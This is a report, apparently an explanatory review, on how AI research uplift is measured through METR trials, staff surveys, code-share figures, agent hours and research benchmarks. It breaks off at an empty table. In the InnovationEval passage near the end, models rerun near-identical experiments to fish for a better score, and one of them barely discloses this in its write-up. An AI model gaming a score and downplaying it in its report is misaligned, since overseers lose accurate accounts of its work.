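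Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI makes the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submit, but it can't correct for the ones they leave out. Suppose a developer has five tasks. Four take five hours each with or without AI, and the fifth takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. Together they take 40 hours without AI and 22 with it, a speedup of 1.8. If the developer submits only the first four, the trial will find no speedup.

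Some developers also dropped tasks after METR assigned those tasks to be done without AI, and one finished none of his. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may explain part of the reluctance to work without AI. Other developers used AI agents, which work through a task on their own, and did something else while they waited. A developer who finishes three tasks in two hours by running three agents at once might record two hours for each task, or six in total.

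METR considers the results a likely lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes slightly further, describing the data as suggesting "material acceleration" from newer models. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that AI had begun to save time by late 2025, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of the amount saved.

Each remedy METR has considered has a drawback. It could run shorter, more intense experiments at higher pay. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, but that would remove an unusual feature of the first trial, in which developers did their own work. It could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. That would make it harder for developers to hold back particular tasks, but those who dislike working without AI would have even more reason not to take part, and METR would need more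 participants to detect the same effect. Trials also get more expensive as AI improves, because METR has to pay for the extra hours that people need without it.

METR has tried estimating time savings from records of people's work with AI instead. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) estimated time savings factors of 1.5 to 13 for seven of its technical staff on tasks they did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. Running several agents at once may explain some of the higher figures. METR treats these numbers as a soft upper bound on how much AI speeds up the staff's work overall, because they cover only tasks the staff chose to give the agent.

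### What people report

The most careful survey so far is the one METR ran from February to April 2026. Its 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. One question asked how much AI had increased their speed. Three others asked about the value of their work, which METR defined as what the respondent, the team or its leadership would find valuable:

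- How many months would it have taken to deliver last month's value without AI?
- How many copies of the respondent, all without AI, would the team need to hire as a replacement?
- What fraction of the value would the respondent have produced without AI?

The median answer was 3 for speed, and the medians for the three value questions were between 1.4 and 2. METR had designed the questions about months and fractions to agree, so someone who said she would have needed two months should also say she would have produced half the value in one. The answers still differed noticeably, so even thoughtful people may not have a stable number in mind.

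METR also asked one of the value questions about different dates. The median respondent put the multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The 1.3 is close to the speedup that developers in METR's first trial believed they were getting in the same months, when AI was slowing them down. Most of the survey respondents were different people doing different work, so 1.3 could still be right for them. They may also have made the same mistake as those developers when recalling the period a year later.

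METR looked closely at the seven people who had claimed a gain of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected the gain was more in quantity than in value.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, which roughly fits the belief that AI makes a large difference. But METR had Claude Opus 4.6 guess the salaries, and some respondents offered more than their entire pay.

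Anthropic has surveyed its own staff much more often, but in less detail. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. According to Kawasaki, in *「仕事の6割でAI活用、生産性50％増」*, they reported using AI in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive, mostly because they produced more rather than saved time. Shibu (2025) adds in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* that they could fully hand over at most 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones. Later figures came from smaller surveys and polls on Slack, the company's internal chat.

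| Date | Who answered | Reported productivity, as a multiple of working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 |
| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 people, for Claude Opus 4.5 | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| April 2026 | 130 people in a Slack poll, for Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 |
| Mid-2026 | Staff using Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 |
| Autumn 2026 | Staff using the best internal model, in informal polls and interviews | About 12 |

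The last two figures come from METR's wider assessment of Anthropic, as The Indian Express reports it. According to Infobae, METR judged that people had put little effort into answering the polls.

### Why the answers run high

Answers about speed include work that people would have skipped without AI, and Anthropic's staff do a lot of it. Kawasaki reports that 27% of the tasks they did with AI in the August 2025 survey were of this kind. If those tasks were of ordinary size and AI was involved in 60% of the staff's work, about a sixth of all their work was work they would otherwise have skipped. A few hours of such work can greatly inflate the reported speedup. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of her week building a small website with AI that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI does nothing for the other 90% of her week, she can truthfully report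 a speedup of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9.

Survey respondents can also easily confuse the volume of their output with its value. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An engineer who has produced eight times as much code may find it hard to correct for this when answering a poll in a chat window.

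Survey respondents may also gain more from AI than their colleagues do. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed completed its survey. Those who used AI most reported the largest gains, and Anthropic's November 2025 figure comes from heavy users alone. METR's second trial had the opposite problem, since it lost the keenest users. For late 2025, the trial gives task speedups of 1.04 and 1.22, and Anthropic's surveys give 1.5 to 2 or more. The true uplift was probably between these figures, although the trial participants and survey respondents had different jobs and the trial timed only individual tasks.

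Anthropic's staff also have reasons for enthusiasm, since they build and sell the product they are rating, and ETV Bharat reports that the company is preparing to list its shares. METR had published the finding that AI slowed developers down, and its staff reported lower gains than any other group in its survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier finding and corrected their answers towards the truth. They may instead have corrected too far, or AI may help less with their kind of work.

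### METR's critique of an Anthropic survey

Enthusiasm doesn't always inflate survey answers. In early 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The model had already passed most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

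METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, found several faults in the survey. The most serious was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people would have ticked the same box whether they each put the chance at 45% or at 1%, and a 45% chance would not justify calling a risk very low.

Three features of the survey's wording encouraged low answers, although METR considered them minor faults. The title referred to ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that requires stricter safeguards. The opening line described staff's answers as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

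Even so, five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported afterwards that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk, so nobody would have found out if some of the other 11 had also misread the question. The reported explanations may still be true, and METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations, had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

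METR also doubted that staff who had spent little time with a model could judge how much better it might perform with improved tools. It did not think the survey established that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it agreed with that conclusion because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

The question was also too narrow for forecasters because, as METR points out, research could speed up enormously while people still set its direction.

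METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, word the questions neutrally, and either add an option for chances below 1% or let respondents enter any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to describe what access each respondent had to the model, and for how long. After its own survey, METR advised companies to ask about value rather than speed, and to survey managers or productivity specialists, who may judge other people's gains more soberly than people judge their own.

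### Whether a biased survey can show a trend

If staff always overstate their uplift by the same factor, their reports still give the correct proportional change. For example, if Anthropic's staff always overstated their uplift threefold, reports of 4 in April and 12 in the autumn would mean true uplifts of about 1.3 and 4, which is still a threefold rise.

This correction works only if the error has a constant form as well as a constant size. The developers in METR's first trial overstated their speedup by a factor of 1.5. In terms of time, they thought that work that would have taken 100 minutes without AI had taken 80 minutes with it, when it had taken 119, so they underestimated the time by 39 minutes. Someone who reports a speedup of 4 believes that the same work took 25 minutes. If they also underestimated the time by 39 minutes, the work took 64 minutes and their true speedup was 1.6.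 The table applies both corrections to the figures from Anthropic's staff.

| Reported by staff | Corrected by dividing by 1.5 | Corrected by adding 39 minutes per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 8.1 | 2.1 |

For 2025 the two corrections nearly agree, and both give results close to those of METR's second trial. By the autumn of 2026 they differ almost fourfold. The correction in minutes implies that uplift has risen by about a third since April, while the other implies that it has tripled. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for April, from his Redwood Research article, happens to match the correction in minutes. But that correction can't hold for all speedups, because it would reduce even an infinite one to 2.6.

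The error in these reports has probably changed too. The five figures come from different groups of people answering different questions, some in a formal survey and others in a chat poll. As AI gets better, people also give it more of the work they would once have skipped, which widens the gap between how much faster they work and how much more value they produce. The reported speedups may therefore have risen faster than the true uplift. Comparisons with work before AI have also become harder. In August 2025 many of Anthropic's staff could remember a recent time when AI did little of their work, but someone who joined in 2026 may never have done the job without it.

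The best comparison in the series is between the last two figures, because METR obtained both from staff of the same company within a few months. A growing error is unlikely to explain all of a doubling over so short a time, and the whole series moves in the same direction as the change between METR's two trials. Uplift at Anthropic therefore probably rose during 2026. The polls can't show whether it tripled or rose by a third, which a forecaster would need to know to judge whether the feedback loop is getting stronger.

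METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would at least keep the respondents and questions constant and would test their forecast of 2.5 for March 2027. It also suggests asking people what payment they would accept to lose AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them, chosen at random. People would have a reason to answer carefully, and a company that did this with its own researchers could compare what they said AI was worth with what they got done without it.

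## Share of code and work done by models

AI companies also record what their models produce, so they can measure AI's contribution without asking anyone to imagine how a month without AI would go. They most often publish the share of new code that AI writes.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google later reported 50% and then 75%. Anthropic measures the share of lines merged into its codebase that its records attribute to Claude. This share rose from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent, to more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's leaders have also said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. Because the definitions differ so much, the figures can't be used to tell which company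 has automated more of its programming.

Even the 80% figure is probably too low. Anthropic also reports that its engineers now merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2024. If people had typed the other 20%, each engineer would be typing up to 1.6 times as much code as an engineer produced in 2024. Yet one employee reported writing no code for about five months. Anthropic says its records miss some of Claude's work, and the unattributed lines include files generated by other software.

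A share can't rise above 100%, so it becomes less informative as it gets close. If an engineer always types 100 lines a day and AI writes the rest, the total is 200 lines a day at a 50% share, 1,000 at 90%, and 10,000 at 99%. Output therefore rises tenfold between 90% and 99%, and once the engineer stops typing, the share stays at 100% however much the total changes. Something similar has happened at Anthropic. By Kwa's account, AI was writing most of the company's code at the end of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times its old level. Two quarters later it was 8 times its old level, a further 3.2-fold rise, while AI's share of the code, already above half, could not have doubled.

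The share also doesn't measure the code's value, because a one-line fix that rescues a training run adds less to the line count than an unused 2,000-line dashboard.

### What eight times as much code implies

The amount of code per person has no ceiling, which makes it a better starting point. Anthropic compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024 in one place and with 2021–2025 in another. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so these baselines aren't quite the same. Kwa uses 2021–2024 and asks how much researcher uplift an eightfold rise implies. He assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, that a new line is worth as much as an old one, and that AI gives no help with anything else. With the Cobb-Douglas function, the answer is:

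researcher uplift = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83

The choice of function has very little effect on Kwa's estimate of uplift because he starts from the amount of code people produced, which also reflects how they chose to spend their time. If he had started from a known coding speedup, the uplift would depend heavily on how easily extra code replaces other work. His table gives the coding speedup that each elasticity would require.

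| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work (σ) | Coding speedup needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent on coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. An eightfold rise in their code output would then require coding to have become about 23 times as fast, which would have freed most of their coding time for other work. If code replaces other work easily, they spend more time coding, and a speedup of about 5 is enough. Extra code is worth less in the first case, which nearly offsets the larger coding speedup.

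They cancel this well only because of a coincidence. Kwa shows that small changes in the elasticity have no effect on uplift when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. If output rose twentyfold instead, his equations would give an uplift of 3.4 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0 at an elasticity of 2. The method therefore becomes less precise as AI writes more code, which is when forecasters will most want to use it.

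The assumption that coding took half of the job affects the uplift estimate much more than the elasticity does. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he is quite unsure of it. The uplift would be 1.87 at 30% and 4.29 at 70%. His assumption that AI helps only with code lowers the estimate. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.22.

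The eightfold average can also mislead, because it is total code divided by the number of contributors, and a few people who run many agents could account for much of it. Suppose nine engineers in ten produce 4 times as much code as before and the tenth produces 44 times as much. The average is still 8, but applying Kwa's formula to each person separately gives an average uplift of 2.46. AI use is uneven at OpenAI, where the median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day at public prices and the top tenth more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

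The average could also be distorted if people who rarely write code had stopped and were no longer counted as contributors. Kwa thinks this is unlikely, and the little evidence available supports him. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that managers at Anthropic now make twice as many code changes as they used to.

### Wordier and less useful code

Kwa sees three plausible ways the true uplift could be below 2. The simplest is that AI writes more lines to do the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their finished changes were somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long with it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a central estimate, though he calls it sketchy. Code would then have really increased by a factor of 8/1.83, or 4.37, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 2.09.

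He doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Most of Anthropic's code was already AI-written when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and the newer models didn't seem much wordier to the people using them, so the later rise to 8 times should be mostly real. But he concedes that researchers who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, which can let it become bloated.

The second problem is that much of the new code may be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. To allow for this, Kwa divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumes that AI speeds up the high-stakes work far less. For example, if researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, the eightfold rise implies that low-stakes code became 22.6 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast.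 The uplift is then 2.49. It ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the splits he finds plausible.

Work that people would once have skipped is especially hard to value. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. If Anthropic hadn't been willing to spend four years of an engineer's time on those errors, the fixes were presumably worth less to it than that time. Measures based on lines of code or hours saved would still count the work in full.

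Third, Kwa's method assumes that researchers divide their time between code and other work in whatever way produces the most research, and they may not. If they write extra code because working with AI is fun, the amount they write overstates its value. This problem seems to deserve more weight than the elasticity, because the whole method infers the value of code from people's decision to write it.

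Kwa's central estimate, after these discounts, is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree, including Nate Rush, who commented on a draft. Rush finds a twofold uplift for a single researcher plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold and the argument no longer holds.

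The table carries three of these assumptions through to the pace of research. It uses Greenblatt's formulas, with compute unchanged.

| Assumption about the new code | Real increase in code | Researcher uplift | Research speedup (software progress) | Research speedup (all AI progress) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8 | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.37 | 2.09 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
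| Rush's discounts for wordiness and low value | 2.5 | 1.58 | 1.29 | 1.19 |

The 1.77 is Kwa's own conversion, which he uses to explain how a large uplift can be compatible with Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI had brought it "well short" of a doubling in its overall pace. Anthropic was describing all of its AI progress, so 1.51 is a better comparison than 1.77, which isn't very far short of 2. Rush's discounts give an uplift almost identical to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for the same spring. An eightfold rise in code is therefore good evidence that AI helps Anthropic's researchers, but we can't tell from it whether the uplift is modest or large until someone measures what the extra code is worth.

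### From code to finished software

Economists outside the AI companies can compare how much code developers write with how much software they finish. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found coding activity up to 180% higher with AI, but releases only 30% higher, with no matching rise in downloads.

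A 180% rise means 2.8 times as much activity. If coding were half of the work, Kwa's formula would turn that into 1.67 times as much output. Releases rose to only 1.3 times their old level, which is what the formula would give if coding were about a quarter of the work (2.8^0.25 = 1.3). With an exponent of 0.25, Anthropic's eightfold rise in code would give an uplift of about 1.7 instead of 2.83.

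This comparison is rough. The 180% is the top of a range, so the typical rise in activity was smaller, and less of it may have been lost between code and releases. A release can also contain more improvements than it used to, and an AI laboratory can learn from an experiment without waiting for customers to download it. Still, the comparison provides evidence that Kwa's calculation lacks, because it measures something closer to the final product. A laboratory could gather similar evidence by counting the improvements that make it into its next model.

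Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew. It now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change, which should relieve the delay, though people still have to decide how far to trust the reviewer.

### Work that Claude "leads"

Code is only part of AI research, so Anthropic has also tried to measure the rest. In September 2026 it published a prototype, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index rates the company's research and development work on a six-level scale taken from Epoch AI.

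| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | People do all the work |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI occasionally helps with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| AL2 | Assists | AI noticeably speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly steers and checks everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and fits the pieces together |
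| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic had its own models rate the work using internal records, including Slack messages. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above, so roughly 65% was at AL3 itself. None of the measured work had reached AL5. This fits Infobae's report that METR was told, during its assessment that autumn, that research at Anthropic advanced mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous contributions. Infobae also reported that METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

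In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index doesn't measure speed. Suppose the 26% refers to the hours the work would have taken people without AI, and that supervising Claude takes a fifth of those hours. If AI gave no help elsewhere, ten hours of work would now take 7.9, an uplift of only 1.26. Help at AL3 would raise the uplift, but the index doesn't show by how much.

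The share can also rise because the total amount of work has grown. If a company's staff lead 100 tasks a month and Claude starts leading 35 extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude leads 26% of all tasks, but the original 100 take as long as before.

The share rose this quickly partly because of how the scale works. Work counts towards the 26% only once it reaches AL4. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a small improvement in Claude could have moved them all up at once. Later, large improvements could barely change the figure if the remaining tasks are far below AL4.

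The ratings are also uncertain. Epoch AI calls its own use of the scale quite subjective, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. A model that rates tasks from Slack messages has only what people wrote, which may leave out time someone spent correcting the result. Anthropic could test for this by picking tasks at random and asking the people who did them to rate them too. It should also use the same model to rate old and new work, since switching models could change the ratings even if the work hadn't changed.

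Rating errors are unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, and other records show people handing over more work in the same months. The index is therefore decent evidence that Claude's role at Anthropic grew quickly in 2026. A harder problem for forecasters, as Epoch AI points out, is that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over to set off an intelligence explosion, so the last few per cent of tasks could matter more than the first 90.

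### Agent hours and OpenAI's "research intern"

Anthropic and OpenAI also count the hours their agents work. At Anthropic, agent hours first exceeded human hours in March 2026, according to Business Today, and by August the agents that employees direct interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. OpenAI reports that agent work overtook human work in its research organisation around June and reached 3.1 agent workdays per human workday by mid-August.

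Agent hours are not equivalent to human hours because Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for people to give them instructions, decisions or approval, according to Business Today. If the sixfold figure includes that waiting, agents work for only about 1.2 of every six hours. The share of sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. More agents would add little unless they also needed less attention.

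In the most prominent claim about AI's role in research, OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

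The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with the claim, since human interns need help too, but it means OpenAI could meet its definition while its researchers still spent much of their day supervising. A forecaster can learn more from the trend in help per task than from the date the company declared the goal met.

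OpenAI also sorted its researchers' use of agents by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Use grew in every category between January and August 2026, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of the text agents wrote. Measuring use by amount of text favours coding over planning. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence and save a month of compute, so even a large role in planning might look small.

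The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown considerably. Requests for help are easier to interpret. Researchers posted less often in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, they hadn't moved to another channel staffed by people. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Wordy code can't inflate the number of requests for help, and the decline suggests that agents had removed a real delay, but it doesn't show how much of the research that delay had been holding back.

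## Tests on research and engineering tasks

OpenAI's researchers choose which work to hand to their agents, so the company's figures can change because the tasks changed or because the AI did. A test avoids this by giving every model the same tasks, and outsiders can run it on any model the public can use. But a test covers only the tasks its designers picked, and most have picked tasks that a program can score.

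### Scoring agents against experts

METR's RE-Bench, released in 2024, consists of seven research engineering problems. In each one, an AI agent gets a working program to improve, the chips to run it and a way to measure its score. Human experts attempt the same problems. In METR's original comparison, agents outscored the experts when both had two hours, but the experts did better when both had much longer. An agent can try its first idea within minutes, while a person may spend most of two hours learning how the program works. With more time, the experts kept building on what they had learned, while the 2024 agents improved little.

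Whether AI beat the experts therefore depended on the time limit. METR (2026) points out that most tests of AI research have either no human results or only a human score at 8 or 40 hours, so they can't show when people would overtake the agents.

MLE-bench, another early test, evaluates agents on 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have since beaten human experts several times on other tasks with automatic scores. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. When it launched in 2025, the best model scored 21% under the standard 12-hour limit, and another scored 26% with 36 hours, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test*. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends the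 idea to other sciences. Rerunning a paper's own code on its own data is easier, and Anthropic reports that AI systems' success rate at this rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later.

Agents did worse when the task was closer to what AI companies do. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one chip to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. The best agent's models scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions the original developers released. Agents' models did beat the developers' on some narrow skills. The developers probably had far more time and computing power, so the gap reflects resources as well as ability.

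### A program that runs 52 times as fast

Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

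Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure is not a real-world training speedup, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. The company's real training runs saw nothing close to a 52-fold gain in efficiency, which would equal more than three and a half years of software progress at the recent rate of a tripling each year. Programmers have already spent years optimising the code that trains frontier models. AlphaEvolve, for example, saved Google only 1% of training time. It was an earlier and weaker system, but most of the difference probably comes from the code it started with.

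The 52-fold gain is easier to interpret as the time a skilled person would need to match it. That person takes four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast, or two to four hours per doubling. A 52-fold gain is 5.7 doublings, which would take 11 to 23 hours if every doubling took the same time. Later doublings are usually harder, so the true figure could be several days. This is still impressive, and Claude can do it many times in parallel, but it is only one engineering task. Someone still has to decide what to train and wait for experiments to finish.

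The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, starts from code that is much harder to improve. Entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) notes that four recent contributions were credited to AI agents as of April 2026, and that the Muon optimizer, which was invented in the contest, has been used to train very large models. Small experiments can therefore produce methods that work at the frontier.

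Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran 153 autonomous attempts by 18 models on a version of the contest that counts training steps. Its agents started from a method that needs 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record was 2,600, only about a fifth fewer. Improving such a program is closer to frontier research than speeding up neglected code. But METR warns that the relevant ideas may already be in the models' training data, so an agent could succeed by remembering a method someone else discovered.

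### METR's time horizon

Scores on different tests are hard to compare. METR's time horizon puts tasks on a common scale by measuring how long they take skilled people. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which that chance is 50%. If b is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model has an 80% chance of success on a task that takes a person three hours. The horizon measures the length of human work a model can do, and the model may finish that work in much less time.

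Anthropic reports that the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. It says Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute software tasks in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks two years later. Those two models alone would give a doubling time of just over three months, so the estimate depends somewhat on the models and period chosen.

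METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. Suppose b is 1 and a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, the longest in the test. If it completes seven, the formula gives a horizon of 37 hours. If it completes nine, the horizon is 144 hours. Completing two more tasks nearly quadruples the estimate, and the test has no tasks long enough to check either estimate.

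Longer tasks create another problem, because researchers have to estimate how long a person would need to complete them. Clark (2026) describes MirrorCode, a programming test by Epoch AI and METR in which Claude Opus 4.7 completed one task in 14 hours at a cost of $251. METR and Epoch AI estimate that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, that range represents about a year of AI progress.

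*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest results. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The update covers only public models, so a company may already have been using a stronger one in its own research.

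### Research without a scoring program

An agent can use an automatic score to check whether each change helped. But in much of AI research, people first have to decide what would count as an answer.

Anthropic had teams of Claude agents work on how a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one, and scored them by how much of the gap between weak and ideal supervision they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

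Kirgis and colleagues used human reviewers instead of an automatic score. In their "shadow evaluations", an agent works on the main question of a high-quality unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't find the answer online, and the reviewers have already spent months on the problem. One question was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a tabular model no longer resembles the data it was designed for.

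Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for running AI models, additional credit for chips and full access to the web. It reviewed the literature and did all the engineering without help, including fixing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments. Both sets of authors found that its initial ideas resembled their own, but they clearly rejected its two papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

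The agents gave up on good ideas too early. In the personas project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small or artificial datasets. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent only $1,130 and $1,235. A larger budget alone would therefore not have helped.

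Kirgis and colleagues had asked 12 of their co-authors, who study these systems, for predictions. Nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question underestimated the agents' engineering, wrongly expecting them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The median prediction was a 30% chance of at least a weak accept for the papers.

Two papers are a very small sample, and reviewers who know that an AI wrote a paper may judge it harshly or prefer their own method. The agents also had days for questions that had taken the authors months. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, produced nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the original agent software probably did not cause them. However, both models are now several releases old.

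Epoch AI's InnovationEval uses a numerical score but still requires agents to find a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a method for improving a model after its initial training. The baseline was SDPO, a published technique in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

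Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results after equal training time, the part of Sol's method that followed the rules achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

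SDPO is a demanding comparison because it worked well enough to publish. Most ideas that researchers try don't, so a typical researcher with one attempt and 3,000 GPU-hours might also have fallen well short. But GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, newer models whose knowledge already included the paper, still didn't match SDPO's results. So having the right idea was not enough, and an agent that can work around broken machines may still be poor at making a known research method work.

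Anthropic has some evidence that its models' research judgment is improving. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers took an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview five months later. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. A researcher who could tell these situations apart would benefit from the advice, but doing so at the time is difficult.

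### Real research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI estimates how often its agents finish researchers' real tasks on their own. In November 2026 it reported that the success rate had roughly doubled since March on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and had grown faster on longer ones. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's formula to those figures, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths for the two groups.

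| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
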